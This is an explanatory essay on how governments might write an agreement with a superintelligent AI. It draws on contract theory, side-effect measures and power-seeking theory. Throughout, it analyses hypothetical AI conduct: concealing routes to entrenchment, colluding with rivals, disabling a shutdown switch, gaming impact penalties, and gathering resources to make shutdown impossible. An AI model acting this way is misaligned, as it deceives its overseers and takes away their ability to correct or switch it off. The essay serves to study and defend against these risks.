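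Suppose that the wrong design would cost the buyer 100 and that correcting it later would cost the seller 20. Correcting it then creates a gain of 80, and the seller receives 40 of that if bargaining power is equal. A seller who knows of the flaw before signing gives up the 40 by pointing it out. Buyers expect this and demand a lower price at the start, but a seller who has found a flaw still has little reason to mention it. Tirole concludes that parties tend to look for bad news for themselves and good news for the other side. His buyer can pay for a correction after delivery, whereas humans could not reverse entrenchment by bargaining.

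The informed party's silence doesn't reveal that it is withholding something, either. In ordinary disclosure models, a buyer who knows that good sellers can produce a certificate distrusts any seller without one, so sellers disclose. Francetich and Schipper (2025) explain in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* that this reasoning fails if the buyer has never heard of the certificate. Negotiators who know only that something may be missing cannot tell when the other party's silence is suspicious.

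Some disclosure may still be selective. Francetich and Schipper model a client who is unaware of some of a contractor's possible costs. If she has overlooked only high costs, contractors with those costs tell her, because she would otherwise offer too little for them to accept. In the simplest version of the model, cheaper contractors tell her too, because the comparison makes them look good. If she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor tells her. By analogy, an AI might readily report that some other system could seize an army, because that would make its own request for hospital records look modest.

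A legal duty could change these incentives if humans could detect violations. Insurance law has a doctrine of concealment for policies that leave out what the insurer knew, but Filiz-Ozbay notes that intent is hard to prove. The governments would have to show that the AI knew of a route when it said nothing, which requires reliable access to its reasoning.

The governments could offer rewards instead, such as extra computing time for every route the AI reports. This should work if the AI values the reward more than the chance to use the route. But if it wants to keep running indefinitely, a route to entrenchment may be worth more to it than anything they can offer. Disclosure also helps less when a route is opaque, because humans may not understand the AI's description of it.

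For an agreement with one AI, these models therefore give little reason to rely on disclosure. If the AI already wants to help humans avoid entrenchment, it may report everything even without a duty to. If it doesn't, it has good reasons to stay silent, and the duty is hard to enforce.

### Disclosure among rival AIs

Competition can change the result. Filiz-Ozbay shows that when several insurers compete and all know every risk, there is an equilibrium in which each offers full cover against every risk and makes no profit. Other equilibria may still leave risks unmentioned. But she also proves that if one hidden loss is bad enough, insurers will always reveal something new to the buyer, at least when they all behave alike. The loss is bad enough if it would leave the buyer at least as badly off as facing all the already known risks without insurance.

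Suppose every insurer covers only the known risks, and competition has reduced profits to zero. One insurer can then profit by warning buyers of a hidden loss and offering to cover it, because buyers will take the warning seriously and switch. Entrenchment is a severe enough loss for the same reasoning to apply, so negotiators might hope that rival AIs, competing for work from the governments, would expose each other's routes to it.

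AIs differ from insurers in two ways, however. An insurer gains nothing from a tsunami, whereas an AI might prefer to keep a route to entrenchment for itself or share it with its rivals. Insurers in the model also cannot invent risks, but an AI could accuse a rival of planning something impossible, and the governments would have to investigate every accusation.

Cold Takes doubts that a balance of power among AIs would help if the AIs' goals differed from humans' and they were willing to coordinate. Yudkowsky and Soares reply similarly to critics who expect other AIs to resist a takeover. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think, and need not be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Rewarding the first AI to report a route would also make collusion less stable if the AIs did not trust one another to stay silent.

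Suppose one AI has found an unlisted route, and each of three rivals independently has a 60% chance of finding it too and a 50% chance of reporting it if found. Each rival then has a 30% chance of warning the humans, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the first AI has found three such routes, and the chances are independent across routes, the chance that its rivals report all three is about 28% (0.657³). If the rivals have agreed to keep quiet, that chance is zero.

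Rival AIs would therefore make disclosure much more likely, but not dependable. Negotiators should want AIs that come from different developers, were trained differently, and cannot communicate privately with each other. Systems built alike may overlook the same routes, or make the same choice about whether to report the ones they find.

They could also organise disclosure in rounds. Francetich and Schipper describe a procedure by Pram and Schipper in which several experts report to a mediator, who combines the reports and shares the result with all of them. The experts then add detail, and the rounds continue until nobody wants to add more. An AI that had noticed only half of a route might complete it after reading a rival's report. This would help an honest AI warn the governments, but it would also teach a dishonest one the route. Sending reports only to humans would be safer but would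 lose some of the benefit of pooling.

### Listing what the AI may do

The negotiators' list of five forbidden steps gives even an otherwise cooperative AI a reason not to disclose irreversible routes the list misses. *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2023) studies a principal who delegates decisions to an agent with more options than she knows about. If her contract names only what the agent may not do, he is free to take any option she has missed, and telling her about it can only reduce his freedom.

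If the contract lists what he may do instead of what he may not, he must tell her about an option before he can use it. Arbital recommends the same reversal for AI because of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. An AI would work within conservative categories of approved strategies, rather than being free to do anything that isn't prohibited.

Suppose the governments replace their five forbidden steps with four permitted actions:

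1. The AI may recommend a treatment to a doctor who asks.
2. It may draw up staff rotas for hospitals.
3. It may schedule freight between registered depots.
4. It may propose new drugs to named laboratories.

It may do nothing else. The two lists treat the routes in the running example as follows.

| What the AI does | Under the five forbidden steps | Under the four permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
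| Opens a factory with one caretaker | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Trains a successor that is not a copy | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Advises on a law that delays any interruption to hospital computing | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Recommends treatments so reliably that hospitals stop training doctors to work without it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Schedules freight in a pattern that only it can adjust | Allowed | Allowed |

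The permitted list blocks the first three without anybody having to foresee them, which is a large improvement. It also changes who suffers from the negotiators' ignorance. Filiz-Ozbay considers an insurance policy that excludes any risk it does not specify. A buyer who thinks the policy mentions every risk assumes that this clause excludes nothing, so she doesn't learn from it that she has missed any. A similar clause in the permitted list binds the AI, and it covers acts that humans have never imagined. Inspectors still have to notice when the AI does something that isn't on the list.

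The permitted list controls the AI's actions, but the last two rows show that a permitted action can have effects nobody listed, such as the hospitals' dependence on the AI.

Permitted actions can also be dangerous in combination. The AI might recommend one heart drug to every hospital because it works best, then schedule deliveries so that no hospital holds more than two days' stock. Each decision saves money and stays within the list, but together they make it dangerous to shut the AI down for more than two days. A list of 40 permitted actions contains 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, but the negotiators would probably have examined the actions one at a time.

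A shorter list reduces this problem but also makes the AI less useful. At the extreme, the governments could allow it only to choose one of 16 ready-made rotas each day. Each choice carries 4 bits of information, so a year of choices carries 1,460 bits, about as much as 180 characters of plain text. The AI would have very little scope to manipulate anybody, but it could not do the medical research the governments engaged it for.

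They are therefore likely to want a longer list, and may have to rely on the AI to tell them what could go on it. Auster and Pavoni show how an agent can exploit this. In their model, the options lie on a scale, and the best one depends on circumstances that only the agent will see. Suppose he always wants an option 0.1 higher than the principal does, and all circumstances between 0 and 1 are equally likely. If she knew every option, she would permit those up to 0.8. But if she knows of nothing close to 0.8, he does best to hide everything between about 0.72 and 0.88 and reveal the rest. She then permits 0.88 as well as the lower options, because otherwise he could go no higher than about 0.72, which is too low for some circumstances. She would have refused 0.88 if she had known about 0.8.

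The AI could do the same with hospitals. It might describe one plan in which it advises on a tenth of cases and waiting lists grow, and another in which it manages nearly every ward, but leave out one in which it advises on half the cases and doctors stay in practice. Auster and Pavoni report some evidence that financial advisers do this. Among about 1,400 Italian retail investors, those who knew less about finance received shorter menus, with products they perceived as more extreme. Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, also find that less aware investors delegate more, which gives the expert a stronger incentive to keep them unaware.

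Auster and Pavoni find that letting the agent ask for additions later helps the principal if her initial knowledge is fixed, because he can propose a useful option when the need arises. But it also gives him a reason to reveal less at the start. With the same figures, the principal gains from allowing later requests only if she already knows of an option within about 0.12 of the ideal limit, and otherwise does better to refuse them. Starting with a short list and extending it at the AI's request is therefore a poor approach for governments that know little about the alternatives. They would do better to get proposals from human experts or rival AIs as well.

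The negotiators can also set limits on the permitted actions. For example, they could let the AI advise on no more than half the cases in any hospital, so that doctors keep practising without it. To know whether half is low enough, they would have to find out how well the hospitals could cope if the AI were shut off.

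## Judging a breach by what humans can still undo

Capping the AI at half of each hospital's cases is an indirect way to protect humans' ability to reverse course. The negotiators could protect it directly by agreeing that any loss of that ability is a breach, whatever caused it. The negotiators would then have to notice when humans can no longer do something they could do before.

### Contracts that refer only to payoffs

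Economists often explain gaps in contracts by saying that nobody can describe every future event. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that this inability need not make the parties worse off. If the parties can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs, they can write the contract in terms of those payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

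In the simplest illustration, a buyer will need one particular good, but neither side knows yet what it will be. The right good will be worth 100 to the buyer, and any other good will be worth nothing. Under the contract, the seller later describes a good, and the buyer either accepts it and pays 100 or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller earns money only by describing the right good, even though the contract doesn't describe it. A payment at signing can divide the gain between them.

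Usually the parties do not know the payoffs in advance either, and each may lie about them later. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives a procedure for getting at the truth when both sides know what the finished good is worth but a court does not:

1. The buyer states what the good is worth to him.
2. The seller may challenge his figure. If she does, he pays her a fine, and she offers him two deals, chosen so that a truthful buyer would prefer one and a liar the other.
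3. If his choice reveals a lie, that deal goes ahead. If it shows that he told the truth, his chosen deal still goes ahead, but she pays a fine twice as large as his.

Suppose the good is worth 100 to the buyer, but he claims it is worth 40. The seller then lets him choose between buying it for 70 and not trading. A buyer who valued it at 40 would refuse, but this one gains 30 by accepting, which exposes his lie. Large enough fines make it better for the buyer to tell the truth from the start and for the seller never to challenge a true statement.

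The negotiators are in a similar position, because they know what outcome they fear but not how the AI might cause it. A rule against leaving humans unable to replace the AI is a contract about payoffs, and the negotiators can fill in the physical details when a real case appears.

Maskin and Tirole's result has an exception that matters for attempted breaches. They imagine a worker whose widget comes out blue if he works and red if he shirks, although the colour doesn't affect its use. If the parties cannot foresee the colours, they cannot base his pay on them, and no procedure can recover the information afterwards, because by then it affects nobody's payoff. Similarly, an AI that tries to copy itself and fails may leave humans with every option they had before. A standard based on lost options would not count the attempt as a breach, so the negotiators would still need to forbid attempted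 copying explicitly.

### The objection about renegotiation

In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, Hart and Moore (1999) answered with a model meant to make the idea of incomplete contracts rigorous. As Maskin explains, their argument assumes that the parties cannot stop themselves from renegotiating when it would benefit both.

In the simple example, the buyer could reject the right good and then offer 50 for it. A seller with no other customer would accept. But if developing the good had cost her 60, she would lose 10, so a seller who foresaw this would never develop it.

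Renegotiation also weakens the fines. The seller's fine for a failed challenge cannot go to the buyer, because the buyer would then have a reason to make even a justified challenge fail. It has to go to a third party, but the buyer and seller would rather renegotiate and split the money than pay it. In Hart and Moore's model, and in a similar one by Segal, there are so many possible goods that no procedure does better than having no contract.

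Maskin and Tirole reply that parties could bind themselves by registering the contract publicly and adding a clause that lets either one reveal a secret second contract and collect a large penalty from the other. Maskin also proposes replacing the challenger's fine with a gamble that gives her an even chance of paying the buyer a large sum or receiving the same sum from him. The gamble punishes her severely if she dislikes risk, but the buyer gains nothing from it on average, so he has no reason to sabotage her challenge.

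In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored*, the economist Luigi Zingales praises Hart for having the courage "to admit defeat" over the foundations of his theory. Contracts often leave out events that the parties could easily have foreseen and described, and more recently Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, have offered a different explanation for these gaps. They argue that settling one case in advance gives the parties a reference point that can make bargaining harder in the cases left out. By analogy, each forbidden step the negotiators list could help the AI argue that an unlisted step was acceptable.

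### Why the result transfers poorly to a superintelligence

The procedure works because the seller knows what the good is worth as well as the buyer does. Humans cannot challenge a false statement about an opaque route unless they know it is false. Even slight doubt can spoil the result. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) proves that the earlier mechanism that inspired Maskin's no longer produces even approximately truthful answers once there are arbitrarily small departures from common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each side knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

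Maskin and Tirole also rely on a court that can check whether an action is possible and can enforce penalties. No court has power over both humanity and a superintelligence. Governments could enforce penalties while they could still switch the AI off, but an entrenched AI could ignore any ruling. The ban on secret second contracts would then be unenforceable too.

Renegotiation is a greater danger here than in a sale, because throwing the switch hurts both sides. Suppose inspectors find that hospitals are becoming dependent on the AI, and the AI offers to halve waiting lists if the governments wait a year. Accepting would leave both sides better off that year, and the same offer will be more tempting the next. A gamble over money is unlikely to deter an AI that expects to escape all future penalties.

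Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect real people to forecast their payoffs. The negotiators can foresee that entrenchment would be a disaster, but they have no good way to estimate its probability under each of the AI's possible plans. They can still borrow the idea of defining a breach by its result, if they can measure that result without relying on the AI's honesty and respond before the AI is entrenched.

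### Measuring lost options

Researchers on AI side effects have developed ways to measure lost options. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted an agent to complete its task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. Their method compares the state the agent has brought about with a chosen baseline state and reduces the agent's reward according to the difference.

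The basic quantity is how reachable one state is from another. If the agent can get from state x to state y in k steps by the best plan available,

reach(x, y) = γ^k,

where γ is a number no greater than 1 that discounts slow journeys. When chance affects the journey, the formula uses the average of γ^k under the best plan. If γ equals 1, reachability is simply the highest achievable probability of ever getting to y.

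Unreachability measures how hard it is to return to the baseline b from the present state s:

U = 1 − reach(s, b).

Relative reachability also takes account of all the other states the agent could have reached from the baseline. With n possible states, it is the average fall in reachability:

RR = (1/n) × Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0),

where the sum runs over every state x. The maximum with zero means that newly opened options do not cancel out lost ones.

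Suppose a country could run its hospitals in ten ways, all reachable from the baseline, which is the present arrangement. Closing one specialist college would make only the present arrangement impossible to restore. Closing every medical school would rule out eight of the ten, including the present one. With γ = 1, relative reachability is 0.1 for the first closure and 0.8 for the second, but unreachability is 1 for both because neither allows a return to the baseline.

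With discounting, the measure falls when an arrangement would take longer to restore, as well as when it can no longer be restored. Suppose each step is a month and γ is 0.99. An arrangement that humans can restore in one month has a reachability of 0.99. If restoring it later comes to take 60 months, its reachability falls to about 0.55, so humans can see that they are losing the option while they still have it.

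Attainable utility, a related measure, replaces states with goals. For each goal g, let V(x, g) be the most that the agent could achieve starting from state x. With m goals,

AU = (1/m) × Σ |V(b, g) − V(s, g)|.

Suppose the goals are running the hospitals for a month without the AI, replacing it with a rival system, and vaccinating everybody within a year. On a scale from 0 to 1, their values have gone from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 at the baseline to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 now. The measure is (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.37. This counts the improvement in vaccination as a change, so an agreement meant to protect human options should count only the losses, which gives (0.6 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.23.

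Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in small simulated grid worlds. In one, a box blocked the agent's way to a goal. The shortest path pushed the box into a corner, where it stuck permanently, and a slightly longer path pushed it to the side, where the agent could still move it. Neither push was strictly reversible, because even after moving the box back, the agent ended up in a different place. Agents penalised for unreachability therefore took the shortest path, whichever baseline the researchers used. Agents penalised by relative reachability or attainable utility nearly always took the longer path. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty separately, so a badly chosen strength is unlikely to explain the difference.

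The experiment is a proof of concept from 2018, and a later revision added attainable utility. The experiment gives no evidence about an AI that runs hospitals, but it shows why an agreement should measure how much humans have lost and not just whether they can return to where they started.

An agreement also can't treat every loss as a breach. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Most useful medical research also closes off some option, even if only by using up a rare sample. The negotiators would therefore need to set an alarm level, the amount of loss at which the agreement calls for a response.

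### Measuring human power

The formulas above measure what the agent can undo, which may differ greatly from what humans can undo. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of such measures, notes that a powerful enough agent can take drastic actions and still keep its ability to achieve its goals. If the AI could staff every hospital with machines within a week, closing the medical schools would hardly reduce its options, but humans might need ten years to train new doctors.

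One of the 2018 paper's later tests shows how much a loss to the agent can differ from a loss to people. An agent could disable a switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. When the baseline was a world in which the agent did nothing, penalties that counted only losses failed to stop it from disabling the switch, but penalties that also counted gains succeeded. A likely reason is that disabling the switch took no options away from the agent and gave it more. People who might have wanted to use the switch suffered a serious loss.

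Negotiators should calculate reachability using only plans that people could carry out with the AI switched off. If they assume the AI will help, they may conclude that humans can reverse almost anything, when people can do so only with its permission.

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure of human power based on how well people could pursue a wide variety of possible goals, given the limits of human reasoning. The measure penalises inequality when combining results for different people, so a gain for one powerful minister does not easily make up for losses among thousands of patients. The paper proposes it as an objective for AI systems, which would estimate it from a model of the world.

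An agreement could not rely on the AI's own estimate of what humans can still undo. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent judged by its own model of the world has an incentive to change the model so that its actions appear harmless. In 2023 they found little research on that problem or on what happens to a measure when an agent's understanding of the world changes. The governments would need their own estimate, even if it were cruder than the AI's.

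### Baselines, weights and the size of the world

The baseline determines which changes count as losses. If it is the world on the day of signing, every later change may count, including those that humans want. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person. Agents penalised by relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state could not be restored once the person had eaten it. An AI judged this way might obstruct a government that wanted to replace an old hospital.

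The baseline could instead be a world in which the AI had never acted. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so some of the penalties gave it a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Naiff and Goel add that reversing old changes can do serious harm because people have since made decisions that depend on them.

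Krakovna and colleagues' preferred baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment and then following the later effects. But doing nothing can be harmful. If an agent driving on a winding road would crash by letting go of the wheel, it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. In the hospital case, dependence makes doing nothing more harmful every year, so almost anything the AI does will look good by comparison.

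A moving baseline also lets small losses go unnoticed. Suppose the alarm is set at a 5% loss of options in a year, and humans lose 2% of what remains each year. No year triggers the alarm, but after 20 years they have lost about a third of their options (1 − 0.98^20). The negotiators could catch this by also comparing each year with the day of signing, leaving out changes that humans deliberately chose. But that exception is dangerous, because in the hospital case ministries deliberately chose every cut in training.

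The formula for relative reachability also gives every state equal weight. Suppose the hospitals could be arranged in 1,000 ways, and humans have replaced the AI in only three of them. The score would be 0.003 for losing those three, but 0.05 for losing 50 that differ only in their catering. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. If the governments gave half of the total weight to the three arrangements without the AI, the score for losing them would be 0.5.

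Somebody has to choose those weights, which brings back part of the problem of writing a list. But the negotiators would be listing outcomes they want to keep possible, and they know far more about those than about the routes by which an AI might eliminate them. Naiff and Goel also think people may agree more readily on whether a change is large than on whether it is good. Several governments could adopt Naiff and Goel's cautious rule and treat a change as large if any one government considers it large.

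The weights cannot come from physics alone. Naiff and Goel describe an argument by Stuart Armstrong in which an AI finds that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that the planets' orbits will shift significantly within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial compared with that shift if measured by the mass displaced.

The number of states is a practical obstacle even with good weights. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a health service can combine in more than a billion ways, and the exact formula needs the reachability between every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this is unworkable beyond very small worlds, and suggest using a representative set of states instead. A random sample could easily miss the important ones. If the AI had made three in every thousand states unreachable, inspectors who picked 200 at random would have about a 55%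 chance of missing all of them (0.997^200). They would do better to test the heavily weighted states directly, starting with whether humans can still run the hospitals themselves.

### When the right to reverse course outlasts the ability

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe the hardest case for this standard in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humans could lose influence over economies, culture and states without any AI seizing power. These institutions have served human interests partly because they depended on people's work and participation. As AI replaces both, the institutions have less reason to respond to people, and formal rights such as voting may not make up for the loss. Loss of human influence over one institution can also spread to others, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence governments.

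In the hospital case, the governments keep the switch and the legal right to use it. The definition of reachability can hide what they have lost, because it assumes that people will follow the best available plan. A state without the AI counts as reachable if the governments could throw the switch and accept the deaths that follow, even if no government would ever do so.

The negotiators could instead estimate the chance that governments would shut the AI down if they had good reason to. Suppose this chance is 90% at signing, 70% after three years and 5% after nine. The practical loss, measured as the drop in this chance since signing, is 0.2 after three years and 0.85 after nine, even though the legal right has not changed. With an alarm level of 0.2, a response would be due after three years, when many experienced staff might still be available to train others.

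Officials may overestimate their own resolve, and the public may not notice what it is losing. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied a more personal kind of disempowerment. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. The study did not measure anyone's ability to shut an AI down, but it gives negotiators a reason not to treat the satisfaction of patients and ministers as evidence that humans are keeping their options open.

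A standard that covers losses "whatever caused them" applies even if the ministries made every cut themselves. The governments would do better to reopen training courses and take wards back from the AI until the hospitals could manage without it, rather than throw the switch. The agreement would therefore have to bind the governments as well as the AI, for example by requiring the governments to keep enough doctors in practice even when the AI could do the work more cheaply.

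## Judging a breach by the resources and power the AI gains

Governments may misjudge what humans can still undo, because they would have to assess their own hospitals and resolve. They could instead measure the resources and power the AI gains. The AI would probably need some mixture of money, energy, computing power, information and human cooperation to entrench itself by any route. The agreement could set a threshold for each and treat any unexplained rise above it as a breach, whatever the AI intended.

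Judging a breach by the resources and power the AI gains would catch several moves that the negotiators' original list missed. A factory with a single caretaker needs machines, metal and electricity. Training a successor takes a great deal of computing power, and buying the gas that power stations run on takes money. Inspectors who read meters and bank statements would have a good chance of noticing all three moves, even if nobody had anticipated them.

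The proposal assumes that every route to entrenchment requires a measurable gain. Its theoretical support comes mostly from a different claim, that almost any capable AI will want to gather resources.

### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2008) opens *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot that sounds harmless. He argues that, without special precautions, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". Nobody has to program these behaviours in, because the robot can't win games while it is off and can win more of them with more computing power. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

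The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguishes final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it adopts as means. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

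Even a modest goal can lead an AI to hoard resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop as long as using more resources has no downside for it.

He adds that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for doing it, or that faces rivals of similar strength. An agreement would add another exception, because an AI that crossed the alarm level would risk being switched off. An AI that would otherwise keep gathering resources might stop just below that level, or look for a route that uses something nobody measures.

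Bostrom thinks people can predict that a superintelligence will pursue resources and power, but not the specific actions it will take. Negotiators would have to foresee those actions to list them in an agreement. This standard appeals to them because they can set a limit on resources by foreseeing only what the AI will accumulate.

### Power as an average over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state the world can be in. V\*(s, γ) is the most reward that an agent starting in state s could collect over time, with γ again discounting what comes later. Their measure is

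POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front stops the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After a permanent shutdown the agent has only one state, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. With n such states its POWER is n/(n + 1), so nine states give 0.9 and 99 give 0.99. Because POWER rises steeply with the first few options and hardly changes with the next ninety, it would be difficult to set an alarm based on it for an AI that already had many options.

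Turner and colleagues prove that if the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, with only the labels changed, the state with more options has at least as much POWER for "most" reward functions. To define "most", they take any distribution over reward functions and swap the rewards among the states in every possible way. At least as many of the resulting distributions give more POWER to the state with more options as give more to the other. Under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is also usually optimal. Shutdown leaves only one option, so under those conditions avoiding it is optimal for most goals in this sense.

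The theorems assume a finite number of states, rewards that add up over time, an agent that always acts optimally, and an environment with the right symmetries. They are about keeping options open, but the paper only conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, relaxes the assumption of perfect play and extends the results to a wide range of decision procedures that designers can direct toward different goals by changing parameters. It also shows that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead the agent to seek it.

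POWER still depends on which distribution of goals somebody chooses. For example, if an agent is known to care only about reaching the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the agent's goals. The agent doesn't have to add up rewards over time, but it must still maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

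Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance and allows any pattern of preferences except complete indifference. He then asks which of two situations such an agent would choose.

Suppose the governments are about to review the AI's contract, and may expand it, renew it unchanged or end it. The AI can raise the chance of any one of these outcomes to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others. With more money, it could raise the chance of any one to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. Every lottery (an assignment of probabilities to the three outcomes) that it can choose without the money lies strictly inside the set it can choose from with the money. Tarsney calls this relation interiority, and proves that an agent with random goals will choose the larger set with probability 1. Whichever lottery the agent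 likes best in the smaller set, the larger set lets it move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The money would raise the chance of success from 40% to 60% for an AI that wants only expansion, and from 70% to 80% for one that wants only to stop the contract from ending.

The money might instead help only with expansion, so that the AI could not make either of the other two outcomes more likely than it could before. The new set then includes the old one without surrounding it, and an AI that wanted the contract to end would gain nothing. For this weaker relation, inclusion, Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose the larger set.

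He suggests that money, energy and computing power can increase power in the sense of interiority because they help with nearly any goal, though he admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". Survival and information also fit the framework, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, and one that learns a fact can still ignore it. The results also imply that an agent will accept a small enough risk to gain power in the sense of interiority. The negotiators therefore have a decent reason to meter all-purpose resources even if they know nothing about the AI's goals.

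But real choices usually close off something the alternatives would leave open, so each relation will rarely hold exactly. Tarsney extends his results to some of these cases by allowing outcomes to be swapped before comparing the sets. With interiority, a random agent is still more likely to choose the larger set. But many pairs of situations still can't be ranked.

### Why one gauge cannot serve every goal

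Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which of two situations a random agent is more likely to prefer, unless people know more about how its goals arose. His short counterexample uses four outcomes.

Suppose the governments could expand the AI's contract, renew it unchanged, give the work to a rival system or switch the AI off. The AI can acquire one of two abilities. A block would let it rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. A boost would let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table shows the chance that the AI achieves its goal.

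| The AI's only aim | With the block | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid being switched off | 1 | 5/6 |
| To have its contract expanded | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An AI with the aim in the top row prefers the block, and one with the aim in the bottom row prefers the boost. Tarsney calls agents "easy to please" if they find most outcomes acceptable. These agents mainly want protection against a few disasters, whereas "hard to please" agents want help reaching a few very good outcomes.

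Two measures that average over goals rate the block and the boost equally. One, which Tarsney considers, takes every possible set of outcomes and averages the highest probability that the agent could give each set. An AI with no influence scores 0.5 on this measure, and the block and the boost both score 31/48, or about 0.65. The other, which Turner and colleagues use, averages the best expected utility over random goals. If the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, both abilities score 0.6.

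Yet the block can reduce the chance of a shutdown to zero, making the governments' switch useless. An alarm set at 0.7 on either gauge would not go off. A gauge that treats all goals alike can miss the gain that matters to this AI.

The governments know how much they care about the switch, which the theory leaves out. They could track the AI's ability to prevent a shutdown separately from its other abilities. This measure would be 1 for the block and 5/6 for the boost, so the governments would at least have a warning about both. But it measures the loss of a human option, so it brings back the difficulty of judging whether the governments would really use the switch.

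### Near-absolute power as a warning

Tarsney's negative result matters less for an AI that might gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility, no position is better than absolute power, whatever the agent wants, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. He contrasts this with a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life. In that world, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what an AI will do.

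This improvement in prediction probably comes too late for an agreement. When the boost can raise the probability of an outcome only to 1/2, an AI that wants to avoid being switched off prefers the block by a margin of 1/6. The margin shrinks as the boost grows stronger, but it falls to 1% only when the boost can raise the probability of any outcome to 97%. By then the AI could use the boost to hold the chance of a shutdown to 1%, and the governments would already have passed the point of no return.

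The result is more useful as a warning about opportunities. If an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, most goals will give it a reason to try, unless its prospects are already excellent or it would lose a great deal by trying. Governments should therefore remove such chances before the AI has gained anything. But to recognise these chances, governments would again have to foresee some of the AI's routes.

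### Doubts about whether AIs will seek power

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow thinks that instrumental convergence is weaker than Bostrom claims. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he considers an agent with randomly selected desires and finds that it tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. But he concludes that people "should not give better than even odds" to its making choices that promote its own survival (quoted in Clark 2026, *The Veto Variable*).

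Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make it valuable by definition. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, more of it is bound to be useful. Tarsney accepts that his positive results are elementary, but replies that they still have consequences, because they show that agents may give up other things to gain power and because they also cover survival and information.

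Clark answers Gallow without using random desires. If an agent needs to keep running to achieve its goal, the possibility of being switched off makes success less likely, other things equal, so the agent has a reason to reduce that possibility. But Clark concedes that a reason of unknown strength is "an incentive, not a prediction".

David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that AIs are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and he argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not show this.

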